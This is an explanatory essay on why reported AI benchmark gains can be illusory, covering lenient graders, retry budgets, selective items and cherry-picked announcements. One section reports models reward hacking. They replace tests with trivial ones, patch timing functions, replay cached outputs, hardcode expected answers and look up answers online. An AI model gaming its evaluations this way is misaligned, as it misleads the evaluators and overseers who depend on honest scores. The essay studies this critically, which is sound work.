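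An agent that does nothing scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. It passes because 38% of these tasks involve requests that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. In SWE-Lancer, the tests are in a password-protected archive, but an agent can replace them without the password, for example with a test that only checks whether 1 equals 1.

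These agents show what a checker would accept, not what real models did. GPT-4o may have earned all of its 35% by solving tasks correctly, but a reader who sees only that score can't tell. An evaluator can easily avoid this doubt by running an empty agent first and reporting its score beside the others.

The KernelBench figure is more debatable. Zhu and colleagues got it by re-examining Sakana's published kernels, counting a kernel as wrong if it failed on inputs of another size. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept sizes fixed in their stricter tests because engineers legitimately tune kernels to one size. The number of wrong answers a checker accepts therefore depends on whether the task was to write the operation in general or for one input size, which the evaluator has to decide before anyone can count the errors.

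### Models that exploit the scoring code

A poorly designed checker can accept a wrong answer that a model gave by mistake. Models that can run code may also find a way around the checker, which researchers call reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, explained in late 2025 that even if the model broke no explicit rule, a solution the evaluator didn't intend means the score no longer measures the intended ability, and the comparison penalises models that did the task as intended. In one of NIST's examples, the evaluation company Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked the site that hosted many of the answers, performance fell by about 15%.

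Exploits of this kind are common where researchers have looked. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks in five benchmarks for agents that work through a command line, and found that frontier models could cheat the checker on 323 of them, or 16%, given only the task description. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a kernel benchmark built to catch cheating, rejected 14.5% of submissions. Some had replaced the function that reads the clock, while others had stored the correct output during the correctness check and replayed it during the timing. In an early training run for *CUDA-L1* (2025), a model trained to write fast kernels, 82 of 250 programs put their work into extra queues that the timer didn't cover, and the overall speedup was measured at 18 times.

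More effort spent on a task can also raise the false-accept rate. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, let agents revise code repeatedly against a visible score, then tested the results on tasks the agents never saw. The visible score improved but the hidden one didn't in 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems. The share of such cases rose from 26.4% after 10 revision steps to 57.8% after 100. The paper calls all of them reward hacking, though some may be ordinary over-tuning to the visible tests. Either way, someone who sees only the visible score would be misled. A developer who gives a new model a longer run than the old one may therefore be raising f along with ability.

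The jump from 14.5% to 46% would require better models to cheat more, and it isn't settled whether they do. In a study cited by NIST, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models impossible versions of standard benchmarks, so that any pass was a cheat, and found that more capable models generally cheated more. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that Anthropic's more capable reasoning models cheated less on a fixed set of programming problems, but they warn that the cheating may have moved to harder problems. An evaluator therefore can't assume that f is the same for two models, or guess which model has the higher f.

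### When the checker rejects right answers

Checkers also reject right answers. If r is the false-reject rate, the share of right answers that the checker marks wrong, the full formula is

observed score = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × f

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, but the checker rejects 40% of its right answers and accepts no wrong ones. The model scores 42%. If someone then repairs the checker and tests the next model, which is no better, it scores 70%. Anyone who compares the two published scores will see a 28-point jump. Zhu and colleagues' audit found a 28-point error in OSWorld, where website changes since the benchmark's creation had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks.

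A checker that rejects right answers can also lead models to cheat. In one problem from Gabor and colleagues' set, any pair of numbers that meets a condition is a correct answer. For the smallest input, every pair of the form (A, 1) works, but the checker accepts only (20250126, 1). OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote the expected answers directly into its program four times on nine such problems, compared with 0.7% of cases on the 145 fair problems.

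The best-known dispute over false rejection concerns *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They gave four kinds of puzzle, at increasing sizes, to reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before answering. A simulator checked every move. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The models did well on small puzzles, but past a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. They also wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, although they had room for more. The researchers concluded that the models had a fundamental limit.

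Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the model Claude Opus as an author. He argued that the collapse came from the scoring. The Apple test included unsolvable River Crossing puzzles, with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the checker failed every answer. Tower of Hanoi takes 2^n − 1 moves for n disks, or 32,767 for fifteen, and a model that had to list them all would exceed its output limit. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, the models did well.

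Apple's defenders had good answers to part of this. The models were already failing at around eight to ten disks. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, which at ten tokens (word fragments) per move is about 10,000 tokens, well under the models' limit of 64,000. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Writing the program is a different test from carrying out the moves, since textbooks contain the program. Lawsen later said that his reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes.

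A month later, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues published a replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They let models solve Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removed the space limit, and the models still had trouble at about eight disks. When they restricted River Crossing to solvable puzzles, the models handled more than 100 pairs. Puzzles that large need a bigger boat, which makes the crossings repetitive, so this success doesn't negate the failure at three pairs. The zero scores on the impossible puzzles were not evidence about reasoning, but the Hanoi failures probably reflected a real weakness in the models of 2025.

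### Validating a model judge

An evaluator who uses a model as judge can estimate f and r by having people check a sample of its verdicts. A single accuracy figure isn't enough, because it doesn't separate false accepts from false rejects. Lange, Sun and colleagues tuned three model judges to screen kernels for different faults, and on balanced sets of 30 they reached 82%, 80% and 73% accuracy. If half of a set is wrong, 80% accuracy means six errors among 30 kernels. The false-accept rate is zero if the judge rejected six good kernels, and 40% if it accepted six bad ones. The sets were also small, and the Wilson interval for 73% of 30 runs from 56% to 86%. Sakana used these judges only to decide which kernels to run on real hardware, where they were tested again, so an error wasted some computing time but didn't affect the score.

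Gabor and colleagues had better results with a judge that looked for cheating in programming solutions. They compared its verdicts with hidden tests and with human review of 27 flagged or doubtful cases, and found it highly effective when the cheating was clear-cut. The hidden tests added little because they failed some honest attempts that missed an edge case and passed three Claude Code solutions whose shortcut happened to work on every test. The researchers only spot-checked the solutions that nothing had flagged, so they know more about the judge's false alarms than about the cheating it missed.

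To estimate f, the judge's false-accept rate, the sample has to contain wrong answers. These should come from each model in the comparison, because the risk is that f differs between models. Most small tests can't supply enough of them. Even if the judge correctly rejects ten wrong answers out of ten, f could still be as high as 31%.

With an estimate of f, and no false rejections, the evaluator can turn the formula round:

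p = (observed score − f) / (1 − f)

For a score of 46% and an f of 40%, the correction recovers the true 10%. But if she estimates f at 35%, it gives 17%, and if she estimates it at 45%, it gives 2%. When a checker is this lenient, the correction is too sensitive to errors in f to be reliable, and she would do better to tighten the checker or read the accepted answers herself.

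## How do repeated attempts inflate a score?

A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets at each item. The dental developer allowed one attempt per job, and the old model solved one of the twelve, or about 8%. Suppose every job was equally hard for it, and she had instead allowed sixteen attempts per job and counted a job as solved if any attempt passed. The old model would then have averaged nine out of twelve, which is what the new model scored with one attempt. A developer can easily reach sixteen attempts without keeping count, by rerunning a job after a crash or rewording a prompt that didn't work.

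### At least one success, or every time

Suppose a model solves an item with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An evaluator doesn't know p. She could make k attempts and note whether any passed, but one yes or no per item is a noisy measurement. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's early coding model Codex, used a better method. They made n attempts at each problem, with n at least as large as k, counted the c successes, and calculated

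pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n recorded attempts, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. The formula gives the share of possible batches of k attempts that include at least one success. With 2 successes in 20 attempts, pass@10 is 1 − 43,758 / 184,756, or 76%. Putting the observed 10% success rate into the first formula gives 65%, and estimates made that way are too low on average. The score for a whole test is the average over its items. Researchers still use this estimator, for example in *CodeForge-MA* (2026).

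Someone who depends on a model usually needs it to succeed every time. The chance that all k attempts succeed is p^k. If a clinic has an agent reconcile its bookings each weekday, the two measures for one week are very different:

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 75% | 99.9% | 24% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
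| 99% | almost 100% | 95% |

An agent with a 75% success rate will almost certainly get the bookings right at least once in the week, but it will go the whole week without a mistake only about a quarter of the time. With more attempts, the first measure approaches 100% and the second approaches zero.

### When ability doubles

Suppose one model has a 5% chance of solving each item in a single attempt, and a second model has a 10% chance. Their scores depend on how many attempts each model gets.

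| Attempts and checker | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt each | 5% | 10% |
| One for the old model, sixteen for the new | 5% | 81% |
| Sixteen each | 56% | 81% |
| One for the old model, sixteen for the new, with a checker that accepts 5% of the new model's wrong answers | 5% | 92% |

Unequal budgets make a 5-point improvement look like a 76-point one. Giving both models sixteen attempts reduces the gap to 25 points, which is still five times the gap at one attempt each. At 100 attempts each, both models score above 99%, so the gap is less than one point. Equal budgets make a comparison fair, but the size of the gap still depends on the budget, so an evaluator should also report the scores for a single attempt.

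The last row combines retries with a lenient checker. By the formula for false accepts, each of the new model's attempts passes with probability 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%, so sixteen attempts give a score of 92%. A model with no ability would pass 5% of its attempts and score 56% under the same checker. If the developer keeps the first attempt that passes, 31% of the solutions she keeps will be wrong, which the score doesn't show. She will have a correct solution for only 63% of the items, compared with 81% under a sound checker.

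These examples show the most that sixteen attempts can add. Retries help less on a real test, where some items are easy and others nearly impossible. Chen and colleagues give three problems that Codex solved on 90%, 17% and 0.5% of attempts, an average of 36%. If its rate had been 36% on each, a hundred attempts would have solved all three practically every time. At 0.5%, a hundred attempts solve the third problem only 39% of the time, so the average across the three is about 80%. On HumanEval, the full test of 164 handwritten Python problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. A reader therefore can't convert a published average from one number of attempts to another without the results for each item.

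The best test settings may also change with the number of attempts. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. For one small version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, since more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one.

### Who picks the winning attempt

Pass@k depends on being able to recognise a correct attempt. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score when an "oracle" that knows the tests in advance picks the best of k attempts. Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training, solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With a hundred attempts and the hidden tests to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. When the researchers instead chose the attempt whose words the model had given the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, a gain of about 7 points rather than 40.

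For some tasks, the user can check answers as well as the evaluator can. A proof checker can confirm a mathematical proof, and a thorough set of tests can confirm a bug fix. In these cases the user gets the full benefit of repeated attempts, and the only downside is the extra runs. A model that succeeds 10% of the time needs ten attempts on average to produce a correct answer.

A majority vote takes the model's most common answer over many attempts at the same question, without checking whether any of them is correct. This helps when the right answer is the most common one and makes results worse otherwise. On a yes-or-no question, a vote over 15 attempts raises a model's chance of being right from 60% to 79%, but lowers it from 40% to 21%. Voting also works only when answers can match exactly, so it suits sums better than programs or essays.

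If the evaluator chooses the best attempt by checking each one against the answer key, the score depends on a step users can't perform, because people who need the model's answer don't have the key.

Making many attempts is a legitimate way to use a model when checking is quick and reliable and the report states the cost of all the attempts, including the failures. If the dental developer's tests run in a minute, sixteen attempts at a bug are well worth making to save an afternoon of her time. If she has to spend twenty minutes reading each attempt, sixteen will take more than five hours, and she might as well fix the bug herself. For an existence claim, such as the Claude Mythos finding that came out of a thousand runs, the number of attempts affects how much the result cost but not whether the claim is true.

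### GPT-4 and the MIT curriculum

One well-known claim depended on the evaluator having the answers. In *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, achieved "a perfect solve rate" on questions from MIT's degrees in mathematics and in electrical engineering and computer science (EECS). They collected 4,550 questions from the problem sets and exams of 30 courses. The perfect score was on 288 questions, randomly sampled from those that had solutions and no images.

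GPT-4 first answered each question without any examples. It then graded its own answer from 0 to 5 points by comparing it with the official solution. If the answer earned less than full marks, GPT-4 tried the question again with the next prompt.

| Prompt added at this stage | Share of the 288 questions solved so far |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 90% |
| The three most similar questions, with their answers | 93% |
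| An instruction to reason step by step | 95% |
| A critique of the previous answer, then a revision | 97% |
| A request to answer as named experts in the subject | 100% |

According to the paper, the process continues "until achieving a perfect score". The grading code, reproduced in an article on Tencent Cloud, tries several critiques in turn and stops when the grader marks an answer correct, so a question could get more than five attempts.

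The paper presents the rise from 90% to 100% as evidence that the prompting techniques work. But the procedure never retried accepted answers, so the score could only go up. Repeating the original question would probably have raised it too, and the table can't separate the effect of a better prompt from that of another try. A student also couldn't use this procedure on a new problem, because without a solution to check against, she wouldn't know when to stop.

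The claim received more than 500 retweets in a day. Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, read the paper on 16 June and soon published a critique. Wccftech (2023) summarises their main findings. Ten questions were unsolvable, so no model could legitimately score 100%. Some of the "similar questions" given as examples contained the answer to the question itself. The code also had errors, including swapped inputs in the function for the first stage, which produced confused replies.

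The students then reran the first stage and began to grade the answers by hand. Of the 96 graded so far, about 58% were correct and 32% incorrect, and the rest were invalid or mostly correct. These grades were provisional because volunteers with PhD-level expertise had done some of the marking and the students hadn't yet double-checked it. If the 96 questions were a fair sample, sampling error can't easily explain the difference from the published 90%. Even if all the invalid and mostly correct answers were counted as correct, the result would be 68%, with a Wilson interval of 58% to 76%.

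The gap also gives a rough estimate of how lenient the GPT-4 grader was. If the true rate was 68% and the grader's figure was 90%, it marked about 70% of wrong answers as correct. The students' run may have differed from the original in other ways, but a grader anywhere near that lenient would mark almost any question as solved within a few attempts.

*Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024), a later study of a similar question from the Swiss university EPFL, used more careful grading, with the staff who wrote the open-ended questions marking GPT-4's answers. It tried eight prompting strategies and reported the average across them, which EPFL gives as 65.8%. The courses were different, so the similarity to the students' figure may be a coincidence, but GPT-4 was clearly useful and still fell well short of 100%.

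On 24 June three MIT professors listed as authors, Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim, issued a statement saying that GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree. According to Wccftech, they also said that their co-author Iddo Drori had posted the paper without the consent of many of the others, although he knew of problems that needed correcting. iSchools' *News Feature* (2023), summarising an article in the Chronicle of Higher Education, adds that instructors had not given permission for the use of their course materials.

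### The Grok 3 launch chart

In February 2025, xAI launched Grok 3 with a chart of scores on that year's AIME, a mathematics competition. The chart showed two versions of Grok 3 scoring above OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Their highest scores came from a majority vote over 64 attempts, called "cons@64" (short for consensus). Kowatek notes that the chart left out o3-mini-high's cons@64 score.

| Model | One attempt | Vote over 64 attempts |
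|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | Not on the chart |

Data Phoenix (2025) reports these scores, and Tech Edition (2025) confirms that both Grok models scored below o3-mini-high on first attempts. xAI's own models also switched order, with the smaller one scoring higher on a single attempt and the larger one scoring higher when the answer was chosen by a vote across attempts.

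AIME answers are whole numbers, so voting is a fair method, and anyone willing to pay for 64 attempts could use it. xAI's mistake was to compare one model's vote with another's single attempt. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had also published misleading charts. Tech Edition points out that OpenAI's charts had mainly compared its own models with each other. An independent researcher later made a chart showing nearly every model's score at 64 votes, which is what xAI should have published.

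Even with the same number of attempts for each model, the ranking would have been uncertain. Grok 3's lead with voting was only two correct answers out of 30. The Wilson interval for 26 correct answers out of 30 is 70% to 95%, which includes both of Grok 3's scores.

### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI

Two months before the Grok 3 launch, OpenAI had reported a result that used far more attempts, and said so. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests run by the foundation ARC Prize. In the first version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on 100 puzzles that were not public:

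| Samples per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 | $2,680 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | $456,000 |

The costs are later estimates based on list prices. Both runs used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra money bought more samples, not longer ones. The extra spending came to more than $38,000 for each additional puzzle solved, while ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

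Repeated attempts can't explain most of this jump. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o had scored 5%. If a model has an average success rate of 5%, six attempts can raise its score to 26% at most, even when someone who knows the answers chooses which attempt to submit. OpenAI's system didn't have access to the answers, although ARC Prize could only guess how it chose among its samples. Training may account for part of the gain, since OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public practice puzzles and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The six-sample score supports ARC Prize's description of the result as a "step-function increase", even without the larger run.

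ARC Prize handled the two budgets well. It published both scores with their sample counts and costs, ranked only the cheaper one because its leaderboard had a $10,000 limit, and began to require costs alongside scores. Someone who remembered only the 87.5% would still have been disappointed by the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that this o3 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium on the same kind of puzzle, and under 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI confirmed that it was a different model from the preview and had not been trained directly on the puzzles, and that users could not buy as much computing as the preview had used. At the high setting, the released model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left that result off the leaderboard because the model tended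 to finish the easier puzzles first.

Today's models score close to the maximum on both tests. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, from November 2026, at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The model also scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it.

The 100% score depends on the test setup. ARC Prize's standard software carries forward only the notes a model saves, while the alternative "provider adapter" also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard software, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the September model scored 62.7% for about $26,000 with the standard software and 99.9% for less, about $19,000, with the adapter.

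ARC Prize's annual contest gives every entrant the same hardware and time, which they can use for as many attempts as they like. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry in which several independent agents each write and test a program for a puzzle, and a further step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. With twelve hours on four modest graphics chips, it scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, close to the o3 preview's score on the easier first version. The contest's winner scored 91.25% on the private puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

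## How does choosing what to test and what to show create a jump?

A comparison is unfair if someone picked the items, or the results to post, after seeing how the models did, even if the checker is sound and each model got the same number of attempts. They are then more likely to keep the new model's lucky results and drop its unlucky ones.

### Items that the old model failed

Suppose the dental developer starts with 40 jobs instead of twelve, and her old model has a 30% chance of solving each one. On a first run, it fails about 28. She keeps those 28 as a test for future models, since she already has a model that can do the others. The old model's score on this test is zero because she kept only the jobs it failed. But if she ran the same model on them again, it would solve about eight, or 30%. If the company had released that model under a new name, she would have seen a jump from 0%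 to about 30%.

When people choose something because of an extreme result that was partly luck, its next result tends to be closer to the average, because the luck doesn't repeat. This effect is called regression to the mean.

The full 30% appears only if every job is equally hard for the model. On a real test, some jobs are nearly impossible, and the model fails them every time. The size of the false jump depends on the intraclass correlation r, the measure of how alike repeated attempts at one item are. If p is the model's success rate on all the jobs, its expected score when it retries the ones it failed once is

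rerun score = p × (1 − r)

Mustahsan and colleagues found r values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA. The old model would score 21% on its own failures at the lowest value and 7% at the highest. Keeping only the jobs that the old model failed three times in a row would reduce the problem but not remove it. If success rates across the jobs follow a beta distribution, a common assumption, the rerun score at an r of 0.3 would fall from 21% to about 13%.

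This has happened with some very hard mathematics problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 conjectures, posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, that were unsolved in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. With one attempt per conjecture and a $300 limit, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two and the other four models settled none. In further attempts, GPT-6 Astra settled three of the 66 it had failed. Someone who used only those 66 as a test, and didn't know that the same model had made all the attempts, would have mistaken the rise from zero to three for progress.

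Two of the three extra solutions probably resulted more from the money spent than from luck, since they cost at least $405 and $617. The third, a proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture about when a network must contain every tree of a given size, cost only $363. The failed attempt had used at least $545, because the researchers had set the limit before they knew the model's real prices. Luck may not fully explain the different results, since the setup also varied between attempts. Most of the failures did repeat, with the model completing 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures without solving any.

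The developer can remove the regression effect by rerunning the old model on her chosen jobs alongside the new one and ignoring its original zero. But her choice of jobs still favours the new model. Suppose each model reliably solves 50 of 100 jobs, and the jobs one solves are unrelated to the jobs the other solves. The new model solves about 25 of the 50 jobs that the old one fails, so it leads by about 50% to 0% on those jobs, however often she reruns the test. If she instead chose the jobs that the new model fails, the old model would lead by about the same margin. On the full set of 100, the two models score the same.

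Failure-based tests are still popular for good reason. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan advises people choosing a model to keep a set of representative problems that current models can't help with, and to try each new release on it. Anthropic similarly tells teams to start from real failures. Such a set can show a developer whether a new model will do jobs she now has to do herself. To find out how much better the model is overall, she also needs to test it on jobs the old model could already do.

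### Results from many testers

A developer who chooses her items fairly can still add to a misleading picture if people mostly post striking results. Suppose 1,000 people each give two models ten tasks, and both models have a 50% chance of solving any task. The chance that the second model leads by five or more tasks is 2.07%, the same as the chance of at least 15 heads in 20 coin tosses. So about 21 of the 1,000 people will see a lead of at least 50 percentage points between equally good models, and about six of those will see a lead of six or more tasks. For scores of 2 and 8, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.02, so a tester who checked for statistical significance would be reassured.

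None of the 21 has done anything wrong, and each can publish an honest account of her tasks and scores. Readers who see 20 such posts might reasonably take them as 20 independent confirmations. If they saw all 1,000 results, they would find the second model ahead in about 412, behind in about 412 and tied in the rest.

Selection also exaggerates real progress. If the second model's true success rate is 60%, an improvement of one task in ten, about 54 of the 1,000 testers will see it lead by five or more tasks. They would be right to post that the new model is better, but their results would overstate the improvement at least fivefold.

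Most of these leads would disappear in a second test. If the 21 testers with two equal models each tried ten new tasks, the chance that any of them would see such a large lead again is only about 35%. A tester can also avoid the problem by running the same test on every major release and always posting the result, as the dental developer could easily do with her folder. Her readers would then know that she would have posted a dull result too.

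### Demonstrations without a count of failures

Someone with a single model can select in the same way, by showing only the best examples from a run. Three impressive clips could come from three attempts by a model that almost always succeeds, or from 60 attempts by one that succeeds 5% of the time. The clips are evidence that the model can do the task, but they don't establish how often it succeeds.

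Adamczewski and Bloom make this criticism of announcements that AI has solved open mathematics problems, calling the announcements "a numerator without a denominator". They quote a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." The announcements also often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and how much mathematicians helped.

In October 2025, OpenAI staff made a claim of this kind in which even the successes were misleading, because ChatGPT had found existing solutions rather than produced new ones. Thomas Bloom, who co-wrote *FrontierMath Erdős*, runs a website that lists Erdős's problems and marks each as open or solved. According to Scientific American, a mathematician named Sawhney used ChatGPT to search the literature and found a reference that settled one of the listed problems. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently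 joined OpenAI, then used it to find existing solutions to nine more and partial solutions to another eleven.

The claim became stronger as others repeated it. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Sellke described the ten problems as "listed as open", which was accurate. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then credited GPT-5 with solving ten "previously unsolved" problems and getting part of the way on eleven more. He didn't say in his post how many problems the model had tried.

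Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Weil deleted his post, and The Decoder reported that the researchers admitted their mistake. Some of the criticism also went too far. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had copied answers from the internet and presented them as its own, but Sawhney and Sellke had asked it to look for existing solutions. The Decoder pointed out that finding scattered papers under inconsistent terminology is a useful skill. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since that October, mostly through literature searches.

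Within seven months, AI had done what Weil's post described. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls it the first historically significant proof by an AI model. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to three more Erdős problems. Bloom, who had corrected the 2025 claim, considers three AI solutions to famous problems, including the unit distance result, a watershed for AI in mathematics. In his own test, GPT-6 Astra later found a counterexample to a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem".

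These proofs show that AI can solve important open problems, however many attempts failed. The number of Erdős problems solved is much weaker evidence of how fast AI is improving, because the problems vary enormously in difficulty. Bloom says that many of the problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known methods.

Several projects now report how many problems they attempted. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier one in which a proof-searching agent tried all 353 Erdős statements then available in a public Lean library and settled nine, or 2.5%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied a large release of new results in October 2026, says that the company also published statistics on how many problems it had attempted. The same month, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems with known, short solutions, and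 published every answer and referee report. The best system solved nine, GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, and a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none. An OpenAI model had solved five of the previous set of ten problems. Publishing everything rules out selective reporting, but chance or easier problems could still explain the difference between five and seven.

### Benchmarks that suit the announcement

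A company launching a model also chooses which tests to mention. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one, but its score on each of 20 benchmarks differs by chance, typically by 3 points in either direction. If the company shows only the five benchmarks with the largest gains, every number on its chart will be correct, but the average gain will be about 3.6 points.

Model announcements draw on so many different tests that developers have plenty of room to choose which results to show. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted 231 different benchmarks in the announcements of 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in just one release. Even the most common, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half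 of the announcements.

Developers had created or helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results, and OpenAI alone had created ten. They also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it presented it as a coding test. Others listed it under headings such as "reasoning", and xAI once used it to show "cost-efficient intelligence".

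Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements work partly as marketing. Their data are consistent with cherry-picking but can't prove it, because they don't include the results that companies left out. A benchmark may appear only once because it came out in December, or because it tests something that only one company's model does. The study also excludes technical documents such as model cards, where companies often report more results. Whether or not companies cherry-pick, the fragmentation makes it hard to tell if a gain is a step change, because that requires earlier models' scores on the same test, and for many of these benchmarks few such scores exist.

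The choice of comparison can matter as much as the choice of test. Chan gives an example from 2024, when Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus and compared it with the scores OpenAI had published for GPT-4 a year earlier. On HumanEval, the Python test described earlier, Opus scored 84.9% and GPT-4 scored 67%. But OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks both had taken. Chan thinks Opus was slightly better than any version of GPT-4, so the announcement exaggerated a real improvement.

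When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it used a more favourable prompt for the new model than for the models it was compared with. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU when told to reason step by step, while the other models were tested without that instruction. Under the same conditions as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which reduced its lead over Claude 3 Opus, at 86.8%, from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI's caption mentioned the instruction for GPT-4o but didn't make clear that the other models were tested without it.

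### The best of 27 private variants

A company can also test many versions of a model and publish the score of the best one. The best-documented case involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

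*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies had tested many models on Chatbot Arena under false names and did not have to publish the results. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor with its own models on the leaderboard.

To see how much this could help, they submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A company that published only the higher score would gain several places in both cases.

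LMArena, which runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company exploits such noise when it picks the highest of several scores. The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one part of the paper, and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed, and the inconsistency between them supports its point. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

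The experiment with identical copies allows a rough check of LMArena's 11-point figure. Each rating had a margin of about 21 points either way. If those were 95% confidence intervals, the highest of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points above its true rating. A 21-point lead predicts winning only 53% of votes, but it could still change the ranking because many models have similar ratings. More votes would shrink both the margin and the gain, so 11 points is plausible.

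LMArena also argued that fresh votes after a model's release soon remove the bias, and promised to label some ratings "provisional" until a model had 2,000 more votes. Fresh votes do correct a rating that was inflated by luck, for the same reason that a second test exposes the lucky testers. When the variants really differ, picking the best one is a sensible way to develop a product, and LMArena considers it a benefit of the site. The published rating is then fair, as long as users get the version that was rated.

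Meta's model Maverick reached second place on a leaderboard ranked by user votes in April 2025, but people who tried it were puzzled that it didn't seem better than models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news report, gives a likely explanation. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it released. Collecting more votes on that version would not have corrected for the difference.

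The unpublished scores would also have helped people judge how well a company builds models, and Willison criticised LMArena's first reply for ignoring this. If Meta's other 26 variants had scored much lower, for example, readers would have known to treat the best one with caution.

### Prompts that become training targets

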